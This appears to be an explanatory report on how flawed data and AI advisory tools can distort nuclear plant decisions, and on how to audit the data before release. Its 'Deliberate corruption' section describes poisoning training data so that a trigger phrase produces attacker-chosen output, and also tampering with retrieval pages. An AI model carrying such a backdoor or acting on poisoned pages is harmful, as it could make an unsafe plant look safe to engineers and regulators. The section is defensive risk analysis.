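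Later corrections may not reveal these mistakes. According to EPRI, an error by the tool almost always shows up as a later change to the report. But staff investigate a report less closely once the tool has rated it minor, so they are less likely to find a reason to change it. The unchanged report can then become a training example for the next version of the tool.

Written evaluations can pass on old mistakes in the same way. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describes a chatbot, piloted at a plant, that drafts reports. The chatbot's training data included completed work orders, procedures and previous corrective-action evaluations. If the people who wrote those evaluations tended to blame human error and overlook worn parts, the chatbot's drafts would probably repeat that bias.

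Published figures mostly describe how much work the tools take over. One unnamed utility in EPRI's report found that its first model could automate about 40% of decisions on whether an equipment problem counted as a functional failure under NRC maintenance rules. The utility began by showing engineers the model's output as a label. The engineering firm Jensen Hughes claims a larger reduction in work in the title of *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Manual Incident Report Review by 60%*. Its tool was also trained on employees' past classifications. Neither figure measures how many reports the tools sorted correctly.

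Some of these systems are beginning to do more than advise. The same utility later let its tool screen qualifying reports automatically and send them directly to management review. ScottMadden asks whether every report still needs to reach the screening committee. If some reports skipped the committee, fewer people would see any that the tool had misjudged.

### The dispute over licensing documents

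In nuclear licensing, an operator shows the regulator that it understands and controls a plant's risks. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue in AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that the documents are a means to that understanding, so using language models to produce them faster doesn't serve the purpose of licensing. This objection would hold even if the models made no errors, because an operator could submit a correct document without having done the thinking behind it.

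They also expect errors, and cite an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly. This is weak evidence about an assistant in 2026, since the models are old and had no document store to search. They also cite a more relevant finding, that many models tend to overgeneralise the conclusions of research they summarise. This error is systematic and resembles the one in the Farley answer, which dropped the brackets that limited the generic figure.

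Guerra and Khlaaf also draw on a March 2025 NASA review by Graydon and Lehman, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can properly generate the arguments in a safety case (the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe). They think training a model on more safety documents would not solve this, because text that resembles old arguments cannot be expected to reveal new ways an argument might be wrong.

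The AI Now report discusses an example from a Microsoft proposal in which a user shows a model a table from one project and asks for a similar one for a project in Pennsylvania. Guerra and Khlaaf object that a qualified person would not need to ask. The model could also carry over details that are true only of the first project. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further and calls for a federal ban on generative AI in permitting.

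Developers answer such criticism by pointing to expert review. Lloyd's Register, which is working with Microsoft on licensing for nuclear-powered ships, describes its AI drafts as "ready for review and refinement". Mapes and colleagues add that page references make an answer easier to check. Their expert reviewer concluded that a language model can, in some cases, produce information needed for uprate applications. Checking may also be much quicker than searching for documents, which takes staff at Diablo Canyon an estimated 15,000 hours a year.

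Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that review is enough. They think finding subtle errors and omissions in convincing text could take longer than writing the document without AI. Their evidence includes a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, but programming is different work, and the tools were from early 2025.

The Farley cases suggest that both sides are partly right. A reviewer who opened the cited table would have seen that it did not contain the design pressure. But the generic page did contain the number 55, so a reviewer would have caught that error only by knowing what the brackets meant or that the plant's own report took precedence. If the system never retrieves an important page, the draft contains no reference to it for a reviewer to check. Expert review is therefore better at catching invented or misattributed facts than at catching omissions or the use of genuine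 documents that do not apply.

### Deliberate corruption

The errors described so far could all arise by accident. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that an attacker could also corrupt training data so that a model produces documents that make an unsafe plant look safe. Such tampering is harder to check for in commercial models because outsiders often do not know where the training data came from.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that this kind of attack may need surprisingly few documents. In their main experiments, about 250 corrupted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on far more clean text, but this did not dilute the effect of the corrupted documents.

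Gibberish is easy to notice, however. The researchers did not test whether so few documents could make a model give a plausible wrong answer about a nuclear plant, or whether the result holds for the much larger models behind leading commercial assistants. Their experiments also covered training but not retrieval, through which an altered page in a plant's document store could affect an answer without any retraining, as a single generic page did in the Farley test.

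## How does a distorted output change a plant decision?

An error in an advisory tool causes harm only when it changes what someone does. For example, an engineer might skip an inspection, defer an overhaul, keep a reactor at full power or dismiss an alarm. The damage depends on how far the tool's estimate is from the true value, how serious the consequences of a wrong choice are, and whether the person believes the estimate.

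### When a probability justifies action

Suppose a monitor gives a probability *p* that a pump is faulty, and an engineer must decide whether to inspect it. C(needless action) is the loss from inspecting a healthy pump. C(miss) is the loss from leaving a faulty pump alone, counting only the damage that a timely inspection would have prevented.

The expected loss is *p* × C(miss) without an inspection and (1 − *p*) × C(needless action) with one. The two are equal at

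*p* = C(needless action) ÷ [C(needless action) + C(miss)],

and above that value the engineer should inspect. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a needless inspection, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. It is then worth inspecting a pump that is 98% likely to be healthy.

More disruptive actions need stronger evidence. The table uses invented costs, where one unit is the cost of a needless inspection, and assumes that each action would avoid a loss of 100 units.

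| Action | Cost if needless | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the pump | 1 | 1% |
| Bring its overhaul forward | 10 | 9% |
| Reduce reactor power | 50 | 33% |

If the true probability is 40% and the tool reports 6%, the engineer will neither reduce power nor bring the overhaul forward. But 6% still justifies an inspection, which would probably reveal the fault. An error that takes the estimate below 1% is more dangerous because nobody will then do an inspection.

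Some tools show only a red or green flag, so the developers have already chosen the probability of a fault at which the flag turns red. A threshold of 50% is right only if missing a fault is as bad as doing a needless inspection.

The cost of needless work is also easy to underestimate. Bye (2026) points out in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that maintenance can introduce latent failures, which are hidden faults that affect safety. If that risk raised the cost of a needless job from 1 unit to 5, the threshold would rise to almost 5%.

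Control-room crews do not work through this formula during an alarm, because engineers have mostly settled such trade-offs beforehand in procedures and operating limits. The formula is more useful for maintenance decisions, where engineers have more discretion.

### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose a pump has a true fault probability of 5%, but the tool reports 0.5%. That is below the 1% threshold for inspection, so the engineer leaves the pump alone. The expected loss from leaving it alone is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, compared with 0.95 × 1, or about 1 unit, from inspecting it.

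A systematic error repeats this loss. If 200 pumps of one design each have a 5% probability of a fault but the tool reports 0.5%, the plant inspects none of them and misses about 10 faults, at a cost of 1,000 units. Inspecting all 200 would have cost 190 units. If the errors had been random, some of the pumps would have scored above 1%, and finding faults in those might have led engineers to check the rest.

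The extra loss from wrongly leaving a pump alone is

[C(needless action) + C(miss)] × (true probability − threshold).

For the pump at 5%, the extra loss from the wrong decision is about 4 units. If the true probability were 1.2% and the tool reported 0.8%, the decision would also be wrong, but the extra loss would be only 0.2 units. Small errors near the threshold therefore do little harm, even when they reverse the decision.

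Overestimates cost less per decision than underestimates. A pump with a true failure probability of 0.5% and a reported one of 5% gets a needless inspection, which adds about half a unit to the expected cost. The greater harm may come later, if engineers tire of false alarms and start to ignore the tool.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 involved no AI, but it shows how a misleading indication can affect a plant. After Unit 2 lost its main feedwater, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit and then stuck open. A control room light showed whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open, not its actual position, so the light went out when the signal stopped, although the valve was still open.

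Operators took the dark light to mean that the valve was closed, but it was open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure in the circuit, was misleadingly high, so operators concluded that the circuit held too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling flow, and much of the core melted.

High temperature readings from the pipe downstream of the valve also indicated the leak, but the valve had already been leaking before the accident, so operators were used to them. An anomaly detector trained on readings from the weeks before the accident would have learned that such temperatures were normal.

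The light worked as designed, but the mistake was to treat the signal as evidence of the valve's position. Developers make a similar mistake if they label a pump "repaired" because someone closed the work order.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people may distrust AI advice and second-guess everything, or trust it so completely that they stop checking it and are no longer an effective backup. The best evidence on how people respond to a systematically wrong tool comes from medicine.

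The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw written cases with test results and a chest X-ray, first without AI and then with AI predictions. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

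| AI prediction | Change in accuracy from 73% unaided (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Accurate model, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased model, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have been a warning. Even so, clinicians using the biased model were only 2.3 percentage points more accurate when they saw the heatmaps, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Better explanations might do more, but a plant should not assume that a similar display on an equipment monitor would protect its engineers from being misled by a biased model.

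Experience reduces the effect of wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review cautions that these figures do not transfer directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

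Other studies found similar but smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a 2025 experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases with and without an AI early-warning tool. The nurses did not reliably recognise when the tool's predictions were wrong. According to AI Frontiers, the researchers think this happened because the tool changed how the nurses thought about the patients, not because the nurses were lazy. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that a good tool and brief training are not enough to keep patients safe.

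*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* reports an experiment closer to plant work. Participants ran a simulated process with a diagnostic aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Both failures made participants less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. When an aid fails visibly, users know they need to make the diagnosis themselves.

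### Bias that outlasts the tool

People can keep making a tool's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked volunteers to judge whether images of made-up tissue samples showed more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave the right answer for most samples, but was always wrong for those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. The table gives the error rates for these samples in the two experiments that had a second phase.

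| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI in the first phase only | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, no AI | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, AI in the first phase only | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, AI in the second phase only | 7% | 37% |

The task was easy, and participants made almost no errors on most other samples. In the third experiment, about 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but many still followed it. Practising without the AI first did not protect them from its errors. Participants who had used the AI also tended to extend its bias to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

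The volunteers were students and online participants, who faced no consequences for a wrong answer. A plant engineer would have more knowledge and more reason to be careful, but the true state of a pump is much harder to see than the colour of most cells in a picture.

Warnings about AI error help somewhat. In the first experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the misleading samples, compared with 20% for those who read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who received no figure. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically clear, and only in the later part of the AI phase. In another experiment, people given a general warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

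The uninformed group estimated the AI's overall error rate at 22%, close to the actual 17%, yet made the most errors. An overall rate does not show which recommendations are wrong. If a monitor is 95% accurate but misses most faults in one pump design, an engineer needs to know about that weakness more than the overall accuracy.

### Does this apply to reactor operators?

*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, 2019) provides some direct evidence. Two licensed operators with 60 years of combined experience worked through ten scenarios in a full-scale simulated control room at Idaho National Laboratory, and the displays showed false information in some of them. The operators kept the plant safe throughout, although its automatic systems sometimes acted before they did.

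Adams concludes that an operator's job is to keep the plant safe by following procedures, not by diagnosing problems. Following procedures should make a crew less dependent on any single diagnosis. But the study had only two participants, too few to estimate an error rate, and the false information came from ordinary displays, not AI advice. Adams proposes that later work try to mislead operators into choosing the wrong procedure. A fault classifier that named the wrong fault could mislead them in this way.

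*Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (2018), which draws on a simulator study of five licensed crews, notes that procedures may not be enough when several problems interact. Crews would then have to rely more on their own diagnosis, and a tool's suggestion could influence them more.

Showing operators what automation is doing can help them. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three simulator experiments with licensed crews. The first two supported this for automation of individual components, such as controllers and interlocks. The paper does not extend that conclusion to the third, in which software carried out whole procedures.

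None of these experiments gave licensed crews systematically wrong advice from an AI tool. In July 2026, Bye still listed as an open question whether operators would trust a language model's wrong diagnosis or distrust a correct one. At the same conference, Cho and Lee (2026) wrote in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that there had been little discussion of how to present AI diagnoses to operators.

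The medical percentages should not be applied to control rooms, because a crew works as a team with procedures, duplicate instruments and automatic protection, while the clinicians in these experiments judged cases alone. The clinicians' situation was closer to that of a maintenance engineer at a desk, who is also more likely to use today's advisory tools. Bye expects oversight to be easier in maintenance because there is more time to analyse the implications, but that advantage disappears if the engineer uses the tool to spend less time on each case.

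### When people ignore good advice

Operators who refuse correct advice also lose help that could improve their diagnosis, as two older experiments suggest. *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* (Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee, 1994) reports that, in a laboratory simulation of a nuclear plant, people with a support system were better at diagnosing multiple failures and faults they had not practised. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that a similar aid improved plant operators' diagnoses in a Norwegian simulator in 1991. Both aids used stored expert knowledge instead of machine learning, but they helped in the cases where a person is most likely to need advice.

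*Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) reports that, in some experiments, people lost confidence more sharply in an algorithm than in a human adviser after a mistake. The same paper cites evidence that experienced people are less inclined to follow algorithms, which protects them from bad advice but also makes them miss some good advice. In a simulated chemical-plant task described in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, participants estimated that a highly reliable support system was only about 75% reliable. Their opinion of it worsened after they experienced its failures.

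Bias can lead to needless distrust. In the earlier example, the classifier trained on balanced data raised 1,018 alarms at a displayed probability of 95%, but only 19 were real. An engineer who checked a few dozen alarms and found no real ones would have good reason to think the tool was broken.

Each alarm had about a 1.9% chance of being real, which is above the 1% threshold for checking it if a miss costs 100 times as much as an inspection. At that ratio, checking every alarm would cost 999 units and ignoring them all would cost 1,900, so the alarms were worth checking even though the displayed probability was badly wrong. With the prior-odds correction, the tool would have shown 1.9%, and a long run of false alarms would have been no surprise.

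### Less turbine maintenance, more reactor trips

The tool in the regulators' turbine example recommends less maintenance, which leads to more turbine trips and therefore more reactor trips. Suppose, with invented figures, that its recommendation saves a plant 30 units a year. The turbine currently causes 0.5 reactor trips a year, each costing 200 units in lost output. Because technicians never recorded many small repairs, the tool predicts that the rate will rise to only 0.55, but it will actually rise to 0.8.

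| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor trips a year | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Yearly cost of extra trips | 10 | 60 |
| Net result for the plant | saves 20 | loses 30 |

The effect on safety is a greater concern than the money. The turbine now places 60% more demands on the reactor's safety systems, although nobody made a decision about those systems. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that existing engineering practices may not highlight this kind of secondary effect.

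Plant staff would also be slow to notice the error. Over two years, they should expect 1.1 trips if the tool is right and 1.6 if it is wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By then, the records from the period of reduced maintenance may already be part of the tool's next training set.

### How decisions shape the next training set

A plant finds most faults where it looks for them, so a tool that directs inspections also influences which faults enter the archive. Suppose a plant has 1,000 pumps of type A and 1,000 of type B, and 5% of each type are faulty. The tool correctly estimates a 5% probability of a fault for each type A pump, but only 0.5% for each type B pump. If engineers inspect only pumps with an estimate above 1%, they inspect every type A pump and no type B pumps.

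They find all 50 faults in type A. In type B, perhaps only 5 of the 50 faults become obvious before the developers collect new data, and the other 45 pumps enter the archive as normal. The recorded fault rate for type B is therefore 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%, which appears to confirm the tool's original estimate. A retrained tool will repeat this wrong estimate, now based on twice as much data.

Correct warnings can also keep failures out of the archive, just as scheduled replacements do. Suppose a tool flags 100 seals, 60 of which would fail within three months if left in place. Technicians immediately replace 50 of them, chosen at random, and about 30 of the other 50 fail. If the developers label each flagged seal by whether it failed, they record about 30 failures in 100 cases, so the next model learns a failure probability of 30% instead of 60%. If technicians had replaced all 100 seals, the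 archive would show no failures among them.

The people who write the records can also pick up the bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI become more biased themselves, across a range of tasks. Vicente and Matute's participants made the same kind of error as the AI even after they stopped using it. An engineer who has learned from a tool to regard certain vibrations as harmless may therefore label them normal in later records. Developers might treat those labels as independent human judgement, especially if the engineer made them without using the tool.

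### When two monitors miss the same fault

A plant might install a second monitor to guard against errors in the first. If each monitor misses 5% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05).

Now suppose 80% of each monitor's misses come from the same gap in their training data, such as a pump design that neither has seen. This is a common-cause failure. The shared gap makes both monitors miss 4% of all faults. Each also misses a further 1% for its own reasons, and these separate misses rarely coincide:

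both miss ≈ 0.8 × 5% + (0.2 × 5%)² = 4% + 0.01%.

| Second monitor | Its own miss rate | Faults missed by both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 5% | 2.5 |
| Shares 80% of its misses with the first | 5% | 40 |
| Weaker, but independent | 10% | 5 |

The shared gap makes a double miss 16 times as likely as it would be if the monitors' errors were independent. A weaker second monitor with independent errors would give far better protection than a good one trained on the same archive. A third monitor with the same gap would barely help, since all three would still miss the same 4%.

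Two monitors from different vendors are not necessarily independent, because both vendors might train on the same industry records or use simulators that omit the same fault. The automatic protection system is more independent because it does not use either monitor's advice.

Human reviewers who see a tool's output may catch fewer of its errors than they would if they judged each case independently. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and its reviewers are as accurate as the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. Without the tool, they would be wrong about 18% of the time, so an independent review would miss the tool's errors in 0.9% of all cases. But those radiologists were wrong about 55% of the time when they saw a wrong suggestion, which would raise the figure to 2.7%. With the inexperienced radiologists' error rate, it would be 4%. Reviewers at a plant could do better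 or worse, but multiplying the tool's error rate by a person's unaided error rate will usually underestimate how many errors get through.

A shared flaw can also make plants seem to confirm each other's results. If twenty plants use the same monitor, and it never learned how a certain pump design fails, the absence of reported problems is weak evidence that the pumps are sound. Agreement between ultrasonic meters at Braidwood 1 misled Exelon in the same way.

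## How can flaws in the data be found and repaired before release?

Developers can find many data flaws before a tool reaches the plant. The checks begin with the records and end with the trained model, because a test score means little if nobody has verified the labels used to calculate it.

### Trace every source

Developers need to know which instrument produced each input, when technicians calibrated or replaced that instrument, and how the readings were processed afterwards. They also need to know who assigned each label, on what evidence and by what rule. This information can reveal gaps that are not visible in the finished data file. At Salem, for example, a rise in inlet pressure is one of the main signs of a fouled waterbox, but staff measured the pressure by hand and only occasionally, so Agarwal and colleagues had to leave it out of their models.

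Training data can be hard to trace. In *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, a review for the Swedish regulator, Håkansson and Blackett (2025) note that even a single plant's data are often spread across separate tools and databases. They compiled 335 nuclear applications of machine learning from earlier surveys. For about two thirds of these applications, the surveys did not state what type of data the developers had used.

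Errors also spread when developers reuse each other's data. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes in older test sets for language models reappeared unchanged in newer ones because people assumed the original labels were correct. Similarly, if several vendors copy a fault list from one industry database, they could copy its errors too.

Tracing data back through its records can reveal replaced sensors, known calibration errors and labels of doubtful origin, but not errors that nobody recorded. At Byron, for example, the records would have led to a feedwater meter that its vendor had confirmed was working as designed.

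### Map what the data cover

A coverage map is a table that lists the conditions the tool will meet and the number of recorded examples of each. The one below uses invented figures for two types of pump.

| Pump type and reactor power | Slight seal leak | Severe seal leak | Bearing wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, full power | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| Type A, reduced power | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Type B, full power | 0 | 3 | 1 |
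| Type B, reduced power | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The archive contains no records of faults in type B pumps at reduced power. It also contains three severe leaks in type B pumps but no slight ones, which is suspicious because most severe leaks probably start small. Crews may have fixed the slight ones without recording them, so the map can reveal a labelling problem as well as a gap.

The table should count separate events, not readings. The 33-day drift at Salem produced 792 hourly readings but was one case of fouling. Similarly, Vieira and colleagues had up to 240 test segments from the University of Ottawa's bearings, but these came from only 24 recordings, and many were nearly alike.

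A map of the training data's coverage has one cell for each combination of conditions, so the number of cells grows quickly. Five power levels, 200 abnormal states and three severities make 3,000 cells, even without equipment types. Most will stay empty, so engineers have to decide which gaps matter for the tool's intended job. The map also leaves out any fault that nobody thought to list, and a cell with plenty of data can still contain wrong readings.

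### Check the readings against physics

In steady operation, the flow of water into a pipe junction must equal the flow out. Suppose the meters on four feedwater lines each read 500 kg/s, a total of 2,000 kg/s, while the meter on the common pipe upstream reads 2,031 kg/s. If each meter has an independent uncertainty of 0.5% (one standard deviation), the uncertainty is 5 kg/s for the four-line total and about 10 kg/s for the common pipe. The difference between the two therefore has an uncertainty of √(5² + 10²), or about 11 kg/s. The gap of 31 kg/s is almost three times that, so at least one meter is probably wrong, although this check cannot identify which one.

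An energy balance works the same way but may be less precise. A reactor that produces 3,600 MW of heat and 1,200 MW of electricity must pass roughly 2,400 MW to the condenser's cooling water. If that water warms by 10 °C, an error of 0.5 °C in the measured rise changes the calculated heat by 5%, or 120 MW. A 1% error in feedwater flow changes the calculated reactor power by only 36 MW, so this balance would not reveal it.

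These checks, along with comparisons between duplicate sensors, can catch offsets, drift, wrong units and misaligned clocks. They fail when both sides of the comparison share an error, as at Braidwood 1, where two sets of ultrasonic meters agreed but were both wrong. They also work poorly while power is changing, because metal and water store or release heat and the balance does not close even with perfect sensors. Data from reactor startups, which are already scarce, are therefore also hard to verify.

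### Audit the labels

In a blind second review, an engineer labels records from the readings and the original notes, without seeing the existing label or a model's prediction. If the sample is random, the result also estimates the error rate for the whole archive. Suppose reviewers check 200 records labelled "normal" and find 6 faults. The estimated error rate for these records is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%. An archive of 10,000 such records would contain roughly 300 faults mislabelled as normal, and the review would have found 6 of them.

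Confident learning uses a model to search for the rest. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out a method that amounts to the following steps:

1. Developers divide the records into, say, five parts. They train a model on four parts and use it to predict the labels in the fifth, then repeat this until every record has probabilities from a model that was not trained on it.
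2. For each class, they take all records with that label and average the probability that the model gave to the class. This average becomes the class's threshold.
3. For each record, they find the classes whose probability reaches the threshold and pick the most probable of these. If it differs from the label, the label is suspect.
4. They count the suspects for each pair of given and suspected labels, and scale the counts to match the total number of records with each label. This estimates how common each kind of mistake is.
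5. They remove the suspect records and train again, giving the remaining records in each class extra weight to make up for the missing ones. A more careful team would first have an engineer review the suspects.

Separate thresholds for each class help find mislabelled records of rare faults. Suppose records labelled "normal" get an average probability of 0.90 for normal, while the rare records labelled "seal failure" average only 0.35 for seal failure. These averages are the thresholds. If a record labelled "normal" gets 0.60 for normal and 0.40 for seal failure, only seal failure reaches its threshold, so the label is suspect. A rule that picked the most probable class would miss this record, because normal is still more probable.

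Step 4 scales by simple proportion. If 1,000 records are labelled "normal", and 760 count as normal, 40 as seal failures and 200 as neither, the estimate is 40 ÷ (760 + 40) × 1,000, or 50 hidden failures.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class and not on the particular case. Plant records may well break this assumption. The method is good at finding labels that break a pattern, but it can miss mistakes that are made consistently. If technicians logged every slight leak as normal, for example, the model would learn that such readings are normal, and no label would look suspect.

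### What label audits have found

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they judged a sample. On average, they confirmed 51% of the flags. The estimated share of wrong labels averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of sketches.

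These are minimum figures, because the workers saw only flagged examples. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, experts also reviewed a sample of unflagged images. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of images had no flag, the total error rate was closer to 20% than to the first estimate of 6%, and only about a quarter of the errors were in flagged images. More than half of the unflagged images with errors showed two of the classes, which some reviewers might not count as a mistake.

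Newer work puts ImageNet's error rate between those two estimates. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used a complete human relabelling of the same 50,000 images and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Another relabelling put the figure at 15.7%, and the two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. A plant that wants reliable labels therefore needs a written rule for borderline cases, such as how much leakage counts as a seal failure.

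Guo also looked at the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. If every model misses a fault record, developers should therefore check its label before they assume the record is difficult and add more like it to make a tougher test. They should not delete such records automatically, because the other 39% of the images had correct labels, and in a plant the correctly labelled records that every model misses might include the faults that matter most.

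A vendor's demonstration of a label-error detector on artificial errors would tend to overstate how well it finds real ones. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), one detector separated wrong labels from right ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99, when researchers had flipped labels at random. On mistakes that people had actually made, the average AUC was between 0.90 and 0.97. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors flagged by confident learning in one image collection did not match the errors that people recognised.

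These methods are probably best used to decide which records people should review first. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes such an audit for a language dataset. A panel of models selected 363 doubtful labels, and independent experts, following a rule fixed in advance, corrected 211 of them. The experts decided every case, whatever the models had predicted. A plant could also add a blind review of a random sample to estimate how many errors the models had missed.

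### Keep near-copies out of the test set

A random split lets near-copies of training examples into the test set, so Vieira and colleagues argue that the split should match how the plant will use the tool. The main ways of splitting the data test different things.

| Data held out for testing | What a good score supports | What training and test sets may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole events | The tool can recognise a new case of a known fault | The same machines |
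| Whole machines | It can work on a replacement machine | The plant's instruments and labelling habits |
| Whole periods | It can work on later data | The same machines and labelling habits |
| A whole plant | It can work at another site | Industry-wide habits and omissions |

Recordings from a healthy machine also need to be kept together in either the training set or the test set. The Case Western bearing collection has only one set-up in which every bearing is healthy. Some researchers separated the faulty bearings but put recordings from that set-up in both sets, which made their models' scores for telling faulty from healthy bearings too high.

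Information can also leak between the training and test data before they are split. If developers scale the readings with an average from the whole archive, or fill gaps using data from both sides of the dividing date, the test readings influence the training data. Gap-filling averages taken over 500 to 700 hours, like those used at Salem, would call for leaving about a month between the training and test periods. Developers should also leave one test set unused until the end, because repeatedly choosing the model that scores best on a test set fits the choice to that set.

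Testing a model on a single split of the data is rarely enough. At Salem, Agarwal and colleagues divided the data into four periods and tested a random forest on each in turn. Its accuracy was 84.2%, 84.3%, 92.3% and 82.5%. A team that followed proper procedure but tested only on the third period would have reported an accuracy eight to ten percentage points higher than in the other periods. The researchers suggest that the cases in the third period were easier to classify.

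### Score each subgroup

An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a tool catches 99% of the common faults, which make up 90% of cases, but only 10% of a rare type that makes up the rest:

0.90 × 99% + 0.10 × 10% = 90.1%.

The overall figure looks respectable, but the tool misses nine out of ten rare faults.

The bearing networks had a milder version of this problem. On the Ottawa data, Vieira and colleagues' best network had an average AUC of 0.93 over four fault types. When the researchers set each threshold to catch 90% of faults, the false alarm rate was 7% for faults in the inner ring, 8% for the outer ring and 9% for the balls, but 46% for the cage, which holds the balls apart. A plant that relied on the average AUC would not know that nearly half of bearings without a cage fault would trigger a cage alarm.

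Developers can use the coverage map to choose the subgroups for which they score the tool. Small groups give imprecise scores. If a tool catches 1 of 10 rare faults, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. With many groups, some will score poorly by chance, so a poor score is a reason to collect more cases before drawing conclusions. Subgroup scores also miss weaknesses in groups that nobody defined, such as pumps with seals from one bad batch.

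### Remove suspected shortcuts and retest

Developers can test for a shortcut by changing the suspected cue and keeping everything else the same. In the earlier vibration logger example, they could reduce the fast recordings to the ordinary recording rate and score them again. If the fault probability for the same pump fell from 0.95 to 0.21, the model was relying on the logger. They can also retrain the model without the cue to see how well it performs on the other inputs alone.

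The Salem study contains a likely shortcut. The temperature of the motor's outboard bearing follows the seasons, and Agarwal and colleagues note that waterboxes fouled more often in winter. In one case, a low bearing temperature counted as evidence of fouling, possibly because it indicated winter. Retraining XGBoost with different inputs removed gave the following F1 scores, which combine the share of fouling alarms that are correct with the share of fouled cases found.

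| Input left out | Training F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in water temperature | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Motor current | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Outboard bearing temperature | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The researchers say that losing the bearing temperature had only a marginal effect, which is true of the training score. But the test score was lowest without it, even lower than without the rise in water temperature, which is directly related to fouling. The test used a single pump, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

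The researchers suggest adding the outdoor temperature as an input to measure the effect of season. A stricter test would replace the bearing temperature with the outdoor temperature. If the score stayed the same, the bearing temperature was probably only indicating the season.

These tests reveal only the cues that someone already suspects. Removing one cue may also leave others that carry the same information. In the X-ray study, almost any part of the image could identify the hospital, so covering the metal markers alone would not have solved the problem.

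### How much does a perfect test prove?

Suppose a tool's true failure rate is *r*. The probability that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which such a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
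| 27 | 10.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

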